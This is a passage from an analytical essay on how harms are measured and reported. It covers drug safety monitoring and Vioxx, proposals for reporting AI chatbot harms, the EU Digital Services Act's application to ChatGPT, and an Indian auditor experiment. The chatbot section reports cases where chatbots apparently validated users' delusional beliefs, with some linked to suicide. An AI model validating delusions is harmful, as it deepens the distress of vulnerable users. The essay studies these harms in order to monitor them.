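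Whether less treatment did harm also depends on how well the drugs work in young people. Le Noury and colleagues found that paroxetine was no better than placebo in Study 329. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence on adolescents as sparse, with incomplete safety reporting and serious reporting problems in some influential trials.

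People still disagree, partly because they use "suicide risk" to mean different things. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes that antidepressants appear to protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. This is compatible with the FDA's analysis, which found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour but had no deaths to count. The paper also corrects the US health secretary, who had wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning covers homicidal behaviour.

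In October 2026, the British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced its own boxed warning for the leaflets in antidepressant packs, which will direct patients to information about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It stressed that it did not want to discourage people from using antidepressants, and that patients should not stop taking them without first talking to a health professional. It seems to have had the American dispute in mind, or at least the same worry.

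## Drug safety monitoring after approval

Drug trials before approval are usually small and short. Once a drug is on sale, millions of people may take it for years, including many who were too old or too ill for the trials, and rarer harms begin to appear. Finding these harms is called pharmacovigilance. The manufacturer does much of this work, but it doesn't control every step from defining a harm to publishing the results.

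| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Naming the events | An international body of regulators and industry groups |
| Defining which events are serious | Legislators and regulators |
| Collecting, coding and forwarding reports | Mostly the company |
| Storing and publishing reports | The regulator |
| Looking for patterns | The regulator and the company, separately |
| Holding patients' health records | Hospitals and insurers |
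| Ordering a new warning | The regulator |

### What the company still decides

The event names come from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which regulators and drug companies developed together in the 1990s. It has five levels, and the lowest contains more than 80,000 phrases. If a patient complains of "feeling queasy", the coder picks that phrase at the lowest level. It falls under "nausea", then "nausea and vomiting symptoms", then two broader headings for digestive problems.

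Le Noury and colleagues used MedDRA to recode Study 329. MedDRA has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and unstable mood, so a coder could still choose the wrong one. But the company must send the reporter's own words along with the code, so the regulator can check the choice. MedDRA also has ready-made searches, including one for suicide and self-injury, that collect related terms from different parts of the dictionary. These searches make regulators less likely to miss a problem that coders have split among several terms.

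Under US rules, an event is serious if it causes death, a danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of these. A hospital admission counts as serious even if the company thinks it was trivial. If a serious event is not on the drug's label, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 days.

*BioDEX* (2023), a project to automate drug safety reports, describes how company staff search the medical literature for possible side effects of their drug, pick out the serious cases, and have clinicians review and refine the details before submission. Companies search widely because regulators can fine them heavily for missing a report. An unnecessary report has few consequences for them, so they have the same reason to over-report as Amazon had when it scanned for abuse images.

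The company is also the first to judge whether its drug caused a suspected side effect, but the rules limit how much depends on that judgement. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report a suspected side effect even if they are unsure that the medicine caused it. In the US, a company must forward such a report even if it thinks the drug was not the cause. But for events in the company's own studies after approval, the 15-day deadline applies only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them.

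### Finding a signal

Most of the reports in these databases are spontaneous, which means that a patient or clinician sent them without being part of a study. To find a possible side effect among millions of them, analysts look for events that make up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Heart attack | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
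| Drug X | 40 (*a*) | 960 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 10,000 (*c*) | 990,000 (*d*) | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Heart attacks make up 4% of the reports on drug X and 1% of the reports on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 5.4. Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, suggested investigating further when a drug has at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Drug X easily meets all three criteria. The FDA relies more on a related statistic that pulls ratios based on very few reports back towards 1.

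A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that drug X makes heart attacks four times as likely, because the PRR can change while the risk stays the same. Suppose a newspaper article about hair loss prompts 1,000 users of drug X to report thinning hair. Heart attacks then fall to 2% of the drug's reports, and the PRR drops to 2. If instead a law firm advertises for heart attack victims and 100 more of them send in reports, the PRR rises to almost 13.

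Publicity can have an even larger effect. In 2007, GSK changed the inactive ingredients of Eltroxin, a thyroid tablet sold in New Zealand, but kept the active ingredient the same. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, amid alarming news coverage (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, BMJ, 2009).

Reports can't be turned into a rate either, because the database doesn't record how many people took the drug. The 40 heart attacks could have happened among 10,000 users or 10 million. The number of unreported heart attacks is also unknown. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of underreporting and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. At that level, 40 reports would mean about 670 heart attacks. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which would put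 the true number between about 220 and 2,000.

Some of the reports are also wrong. BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* quotes the FDA's warning that there is "no certainty that a suspected drug caused the event", and adds that it may not have been medically confirmed. A signal is therefore a reason to investigate, which requires other data.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999 under the name Vioxx. As intended, it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs, but it also caused heart attacks. Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to detecting this because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to blame the painkiller. A doctor who sees sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult, by contrast, will probably suspect a new drug.

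The first strong evidence that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks came from Merck's VIGOR trial, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2000. The trial compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The article reported percentages that corresponded to 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

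Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks near the end of the trial, bringing the count to 20, against 4 in the comparison group. All three were among the many patients with no existing heart condition that called for aspirin. The article had reported no significant difference among those patients, and the new cases raised their count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. In 2005, the journal's editors stated that two authors, both Merck employees, had known about these cases months before publication.

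The authors replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date they had set in advance. The editors answered that Merck had chosen the date shortly before the trial ended, and that the trial counted stomach problems, which Vioxx was meant to prevent, for a month longer than heart problems, which it might cause.

APPROVe, a later Merck trial, tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. The control group took a placebo, so a comparison drug that protected the heart could not explain any difference between the groups. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

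The published analysis of APPROVe left out events more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment, so it could miss harm that persisted after treatment ended. The article also reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which was useful to Merck in lawsuits by people who had taken Vioxx for a shorter time. In 2006, Merck disclosed that it had reported the result of a different statistical test from the one it had described. The described test gave a p-value of 0.07, not 0.01, and the journal removed the 18-month claim.

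The FDA knew about all 20 heart attacks in VIGOR before its advisers met in February 2001, but Vioxx's label did not change until April 2002. The agency could not order new wording and had to negotiate with Merck. David Graham, an FDA scientist, later studied 1.4 million patients of the health system Kaiser Permanente and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The data for such a study existed while the drug was on sale, but the FDA had no routine way to use them. According to the FDA's history of its monitoring programme, the agency could generally work with only one health system at a time.

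A 2007 act of Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and require new safety studies after a drug is approved. It also made companies post the results of many trials in a public registry, which makes it harder to leave out adverse events that reflect badly on a drug. The act required the FDA to build a system that could search the health data of at least 100 million people.

The power to require studies has had mixed results. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of the 85 studies that companies owed on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 of them.

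### Sentinel

The FDA's system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and launched fully in 2016, nine years after the law. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that insurers and health systems keep their own data and control access to them. They convert their records into a common format, remove or mask details that directly identify patients, each run the same program, and return de-identified results to an operations centre. Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads that centre, and other participants include the insurers Aetna and Humana, according to the Sentinel Initiative.

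Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new painkiller causes more heart attacks than an old one. It decides which billing codes count as a heart attack and how long after the first prescription to look. The partners might find 300 heart attacks among 100,000 people who started the new drug and 200 among the same number who started the old one. That gives rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, which analysts can adjust for differences in age and health. Prescription records show how many people started each drug, which spontaneous reports don't, and a heart attack counts even if nobody suspected the drug.

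The manufacturer doesn't choose the codes, run the program or hold the records. Insurers pay for the drugs, so they may have their own interests, but they don't choose the question either. After each update, software checks for missing or inconsistent data, and staff at the operations centre compare the new data with the previous version. A partner has to explain anything odd before the FDA can use its data.

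A billing code is still a kind of detector, and it can be wrong. Sentinel also misses illnesses that never led to medical care, which would include most suicidal thoughts that patients keep to themselves. Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's standard tools insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns, mainly because insurance claims lacked the necessary information.

Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that new data on about 138.7 million people are flowing into the system. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), minutes of a December meeting with industry, the FDA had completed 784 analyses since 2016. Their results included 12 label changes, four safety announcements and one withdrawal. Many of the other analyses were probably useful too, because finding no extra risk can spare patients a needless warning.

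Drug companies' fees to the FDA pay for part of Sentinel, so it is not completely independent of them. The FDA can require a company to run a new study only if existing reports and Sentinel can't answer the safety question, which gives companies a financial reason to want Sentinel found sufficient. At the December meeting, industry representatives said they expected the FDA to find it sufficient more often.

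### New databases in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, the FDA began publishing drug side effect reports daily instead of quarterly (HealthDay, *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events*, 2025). On 11 March 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases for drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. Together, those databases had handled about 6 million reports a year at a cost of $37 million. The FDA expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years.

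Outsiders can now spot or misread a cluster of reports sooner, and news coverage of a misreading may prompt more reports. The new system doesn't show how many people took a drug. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the launch didn't change what companies have to submit.

Some of the processing may soon need fewer people. In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues, who work at the FDA, find that routine tasks such as checking whether a report is complete, spotting duplicates and extracting details are increasingly suitable for automation.

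The FDA plans a larger change to Sentinel. At a meeting in November 2025, it told industry that Sentinel 3.0 would put all the data on one central platform, where FDA staff could analyse them directly. This would give the agency more control and reduce its need for outside experts, but the data would no longer stay with the insurers and hospitals.

The plan has since changed. HigherGov's *Sentinel 3.0 2026 Updated Market Research*, a copy of an FDA notice to contractors, describes a government-owned repository and a single main contractor that might obtain and license the data. Meanwhile, the existing system continues under a temporary contract with Harvard Pilgrim, worth up to $31.7 million and extendable to September 2027 (HigherGov, 2026).

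### Proposals to monitor AI in the same way

Several researchers want a similar reporting system for chatbots. British patients and clinicians use the Yellow Card scheme to report side effects, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting it to cover mental health harms from AI. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and their families. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also discusses government-run incident reporting.

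*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a more detailed design based on 11 existing reporting systems in fields such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and users and others could report milder harms voluntarily. The paper recommends starting narrowly because vague rules could leave the agency with too many low-quality reports. It also suggests legal protection for people who report in good faith.

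Under such a system, an event triggers the report, so a company has less discretion than when it assesses its own risks. The system would also have given Allan Brooks somewhere to send his complaint about ChatGPT other than OpenAI's support staff. Someone other than the developers would need to define the severe events. MedDRA already has terms for a user's suicide attempt or delusion, but it wasn't designed to describe what the chatbot did.

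Researchers have collected such reports on a small scale. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. Raters found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had apparently validated the beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. The participants chose to come forward and nobody verified their accounts, so the paper rightly treats the results as early signals and not as evidence of how common such harm is.

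The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, has a similar limitation. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that it overrepresents attention-grabbing cases because it depends on journalism. Its records are also hard to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked at 12 records from 2025 about chatbots and self-harm. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases into one story. One of those three was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so a single record can represent one person or more than a million.

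Unlike news reports, health records don't depend on a journalist's interest. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, describes a Danish study that searched psychiatric notes from a population of 1.5 million for mentions of chatbots. It found 38 cases of harm between September 2022 and June 2025. The true number is probably higher, since a case was counted only if a clinician learned about the chatbot use and recorded it.

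The most serious objection to the comparison with drugs is that AI products change too much for reports about them to be combined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because the patients took the same molecule and had comparable reactions. AI developers and their customers keep modifying models, and each change can alter the risks. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) likewise warns that AI systems change with updates and depend on context in ways that drugs don't.

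In the drug X example, 40 heart attacks were enough for a clear signal. If the product had been a chatbot with 20 versions in the same period, there might have been two reports per version, too few for a signal. Pooling the reports would provide enough, but the total might reflect a fault the developer had already fixed, or hide a new one. OpenAI made much the same argument about Brooks when it said he had talked to an earlier version.

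European regulators ask for the batch number in reports on vaccines and other biological medicines, because small differences in manufacturing can matter. Developers could just as easily attach the model version and its settings to each report. Two users' experiences still wouldn't be comparable, since a chatbot may respond differently to someone after three weeks of conversation than it did on the first day. This makes it hard to compare versions precisely, but it is much less of an obstacle to noticing that something has gone wrong.

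Drug companies also have more reason to follow reporting rules than AI developers would. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that drug companies can't sell a drug without the regulator's approval, whereas large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of business. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company will soon need approval for its next product, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency.

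Even with full cooperation, reports alone would not produce reliable rates. Suicidal thoughts, like heart attacks, are common in people who never used the product, so a moderate increase among chatbot users could go unnoticed, as the increase in heart attacks among Vioxx users did. Finding it would take something like Sentinel, which relies on insurers having records of both prescriptions and illnesses. No equivalent organisation has records of both chatbot use and its consequences, because the developer has the conversations while hospitals and insurers have the diagnoses. Researchers could connect the two for patients who agree to share their chat histories, though the people in the most serious trouble may be the least likely to agree.

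## The EU's Digital Services Act and its extension to ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes online services report how they moderate content. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has been one of these services since August 2026. The Act takes some measurement decisions away from companies, but it leaves them more of the important ones than drug safety law does.

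| Decision | What the Act settles | What the platform still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 17 category names for logging moderation decisions | Its own rules, and which category a decision belongs in |
| Accuracy of detectors | Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall | How to calculate them, and how accurate to be |
| Publication | The format and timing of reports | Whether to publish anything further |
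| Outside checks | A yearly audit, and data access for approved researchers | Which auditor to hire |

The Act does not require platforms to estimate prevalence, so figures like Meta's remain voluntary.

### How accurate platforms say their detectors are

Article 15 of the Act requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but doesn't specify how to calculate them. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), by Wei, Zufall and Jia, proposed using precision and recall, estimated from random samples. The European Commission, which supervises the largest services, later issued common templates that include precision, recall and accuracy. Companies had to start collecting data for these templates in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026, according to the Commission's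 *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from eight social media platforms. Most platforms claimed their detectors were near-perfect, but some of the recall figures were very low.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
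|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube can report 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for the same detector because most content breaks no rules. If both figures come from the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules, and the detector caught roughly one violation in 670. A detector that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its detector misses almost half of all violations.

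YouTube may also have used an unusual definition of recall. Trujillo and colleagues think the huge gap between its figures for ads and for other content raises questions about how to interpret them. The templates require companies to describe their methods, which should help readers understand such differences, but companies can still choose different methods.

The largest platforms must also report accuracy for each official EU language, which could expose a detector that works well in English but badly in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its users' content.

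In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, three Meta employees describe how a company could exploit the freedom to define accuracy (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). A platform could calculate accuracy as the share of removals that it did not reverse on appeal. If it removes 1,000 posts and reverses 40 of those removals, its accuracy is 96%. If it becomes stricter about appeals and reverses only ten, its accuracy rises to 99%, although it made just as many mistakes.

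They suggest using appeals to check whether a platform has met a target it set in advance. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, and later reverses 47,000 out of a million (4.7%) on appeal, it has missed its target. Any mistakes that nobody appealed would only add to the 4.7%, so it doesn't matter that people who appeal are unrepresentative. The conclusion would hold unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves wrong.

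There is plenty of data for such a check. Agarwal and colleagues cite Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. But the Act does not require anyone to set a target. If it did, a platform could choose one it was sure to meet. The check also can't show that a platform has met its target, since many people with good grounds to appeal never do.

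### The decision database

Platforms must also log each moderation decision in a public database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry gives the type of content, the reason for the decision and whether the platform used automation. It also places the decision in one of 17 categories, 14 of which name a type of harmful or illegal content, such as scams or self-harm. The other three are catch-alls. The database leaves out the content itself to protect privacy, so outsiders can't recode the decisions as the Columbia researchers recoded suicidal events.

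The shared categories standardise definitions less than they seem to. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (2024) that more than 99.8% of the logged decisions rest on the platform's own terms, not on a law. Platforms therefore mostly remove content under their own rules and report it under the EU's category names. If Meta allowed insults that it used to ban, new removals of those insults would stop appearing in the database, even though the category's name stayed the same.

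Platforms also use the categories vaguely. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion decisions that eight platforms made between March and October 2024, around the European Parliament elections. One catch-all label covers material as varied as nudity, prohibited goods and age restrictions. On average, it accounted for 42.7% of a platform's decisions in the database's first 100 days and 41.0% in the last 100 days of the study. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X came to use it more, while YouTube and Snapchat came to use it much less.

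This vagueness made it hard to tell whether the platforms had done anything about the elections. In their own risk assessments, the platforms described measures such as extra monitoring and dedicated teams, but Tessa and colleagues found no clear change in the number or speed of decisions. The measures may have been preventive, in which case they would not show up as removals, or the labels may have hidden them.

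LinkedIn was the exception. On 11 September 2024, it removed an unusual number of comments and labelled them as harmful to civic discourse or elections. Most were about 45 days old, so people had posted them between the parliamentary vote and the election of the Commission's president. The researchers could connect the surge to the elections only because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category.

A platform's entries in the database may also contradict its own reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for the second half of 2025, when the eight platforms logged 630 million decisions. The figures below cover actions platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms. The two columns should, in principle, match.

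| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

X reported 20.9 million such actions and logged none of them. Almost all the decisions it did log concerned synthetic media. X claimed to have made them without automation on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

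The platforms don't seem to have planned these mismatches to make themselves look good. For actions that began with a user's report of illegal content, Snapchat's discrepancy is in the opposite direction, with 1.76 million in the database and about 3,000 in its own report. Separate teams may be counting different things, and Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which figure is more accurate. Nobody would have found these differences if each platform had published only one set of numbers.

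Some of the vagueness may be the Commission's fault. Ranucci and colleagues compared the 17 categories with the terms of 31 services and found that the categories overlap. For example, the catch-all for other violations of a platform's terms includes age restrictions, although the protection of minors has its own category. Anything a platform bans also violates its terms, so the catch-all is never strictly wrong, and a cautious company could prefer it even if it had nothing to hide.

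### Auditors and researchers

Under Article 37, an independent auditor must check each of the largest services at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor must not have sold the company related services during the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully when the companies they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

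The first audits, completed in 2024, found breaches at several platforms. An audit covers everything from advertising to complaint handling, and accuracy figures are a small part of it. An auditor can confirm that a platform published its recall and explained the method, but has less basis for objecting to a recall of 52%, since the Act sets no minimum.

Comparing an audit with a company's other disclosures can reveal more than the audit alone. Agarwal and colleagues describe a study by Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn that compared Instagram's reports, database entries, risk assessment and audit. They treat discrepancies as reasons to investigate, not as proof of bad moderation. They also found that platforms report automated accuracy under labels with different meanings, such as "automation overturn rate" and "specific accuracy".

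Article 40 lets researchers ask a platform for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data if they are studying risks to the EU. A national regulator checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, then sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator makes the final decision.

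Unlike the academics who advised Facebook in 2019, approved researchers have a legal right to data, and the company can't choose them. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It is too early to say how well the system works in general. Much of the published criticism of researcher access dates from before October 2025 and concerns public data.

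The Commission has shown that it will punish companies for obstructing researchers. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for keeping researchers from getting public data, as well as for its misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate archive of advertisements. The fine was not for the implausible entries in the decision database. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites the Commission's decision against X as a precedent for interpreting the Act broadly.

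### How much of ChatGPT the Act covers

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal. That was about three and a half times the threshold for designation. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules. Violations can lead to fines of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

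The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web. It is unclear how far the designation extends beyond searches. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. The Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but it may not apply if they go on to discuss whom to vote for.

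This matters for mental health because people in distress often talk to ChatGPT about things that don't require a web search. On a narrow reading, the Act might cover only the answer in which ChatGPT looked up the number of a local crisis line, and not the rest of a conversation about suicide.

The Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function could be one of these. They acknowledge a precedent for a narrower approach, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. They expect many of these questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise OpenAI.

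Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it doesn't search the web, because it retrieves knowledge it absorbed from the internet during training. On this reading, the Digital Services Act would cover far more conversations, as ChatGPT uses web search for only 46% of queries, according to an estimate they cite. But the EU text they rely on, a recital of the AI Act, describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge. That description fits ChatGPT much better when it uses web search than when it doesn't.

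They also consider ChatGPT partly a platform, because users can create and share customised versions of it. The label affects OpenAI's legal duties and protections. Online platforms must log their moderation decisions in the public database, which OpenAI probably won't have to do for a search engine. But Stan points out that platforms have legal protection for content that others upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that its answers were someone else's content, which could have helped OpenAI avoid liability for them.

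### What OpenAI would have to disclose

At present, OpenAI publishes figures on distress among its users only when it chooses to. The Act will require it to assess risks every year, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that OpenAI must also assess these risks before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on them. A feature that makes ChatGPT a more convincing companion could plausibly qualify.

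OpenAI will have to publish its risk assessments, what it did about the risks, and the auditor's reports, though it can remove confidential information. It has up to three months after receiving the audit to publish these, so the public may not see its first assessment until 2028. It must also publish regular moderation reports and an archive of the ads it shows in ChatGPT.

None of these documents has to include the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI could include its weekly rates in the risk assessment or describe the risk in words. If it published a rate, it could keep its own taxonomy and would not necessarily have to say how many cases its detector misses. The duty to report accuracy covers content moderation, which the Act defines as dealing with users' content that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. Detecting despair in order to give a more careful answer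 falls outside that definition.

The Commission could get more information than the public. It can order a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it has tested them. That explanation could include the sensitivity and specificity that OpenAI left out of its October post. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* adds that Ireland's media regulator may also be able to demand data from OpenAI.

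Approved researchers might be able to request a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and have clinicians label it blind, as the FDA's experts did for antidepressants. The right to public data would help little, because almost all conversations with ChatGPT are private. Any such request would depend on whether the Act covers the chat function, and OpenAI could raise a serious objection about its users' privacy.

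### Counting removals and measuring dependence

The Act's categories come from social media, where the harmful thing is usually a post that the platform can remove. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over hundreds of messages, none of which breaks a rule. If OpenAI had applied the database's method to Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT, it might have logged nothing.

The categories already fit some services badly. Ranucci and colleagues used a language model to match the 14 specific categories to each service's terms, and it matched only two to Wikipedia's. The model made many mistakes, but most were false matches, so the result for Wikipedia is probably close to correct. They recommend keeping a common core of categories and adding others for particular types of service. For chatbots, the Commission could add a category for emotional dependence, but providers would have to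 count affected users instead of removals.

Supporters of the designation can reply that the duty to assess risks doesn't depend on removals. Mental well-being is on the Commission's list of risks, and a chatbot can damage it without producing any illegal content. This is a good answer to the complaint that the Act ignores such harm, but OpenAI would still decide what counts as dependence and how to measure it, at least until the Commission or an auditor objected.

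Outsiders would also have less to check OpenAI's claims against. When platforms said they had taken special measures for the 2024 elections, Tessa and colleagues could look for signs of those measures in 1.58 billion logged moderation decisions. There is no comparable public record of what ChatGPT says to people in distress.

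## An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Digital Services Act, each platform hires and pays its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired and paid their own pollution auditors when economists and the state's environmental regulator tested a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment. At those plants, false reports that pollution was within the legal limit fell by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

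### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

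Audits were so cheap that some auditors were probably skipping measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. An auditor known for leniency could expect more business, and had no reason to pay a laboratory if the plant had already agreed with him on the result. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

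### The new rules

The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the audit report said.

Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind, then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the two sets of readings matched. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

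Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. The auditors there had no warning that this might happen, and the regulator never saw the results.

### False reports

The signs of false reporting were especially clear for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

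The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some plants were cleaner than their audits suggested. Duflo and colleagues think writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper for an auditor than taking a proper sample. The false readings helped the plants on average, but some were reported because the auditor hadn't measured.

For all pollutants together, the approximate shares of readings within the limit were as follows:

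| | According to auditors | According to the colleges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system removed 81% of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particulate matter, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

The colleges' readings rule out two innocent explanations for the bunching. Plants might have cleaned their smoke just enough to meet the limit, because cleaning costs money, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the colleges' readings should have clustered in the same place, but they did not.

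Auditors under the new system reported more pollution, which could mean that they were more honest or that their plants were dirtier. Subtracting the college's reading from the auditor's, for the same pollutant at the same plant, removes the plant's real pollution and leaves the difference in reporting. Any single difference might be due to chance, because emissions change from day to day. But chance should raise about as many readings as it lowers, so it probably doesn't explain why auditors' readings under the old system were too low on average.

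Plants' preparation for audits can't explain the results. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so a plant could have switched on its filters for the audit and an honest auditor would have recorded clean smoke. But plants in the new system also knew the audit dates and had, if anything, more reason to prepare. Their auditors' readings were still much closer to the colleges'.

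### Actual emissions

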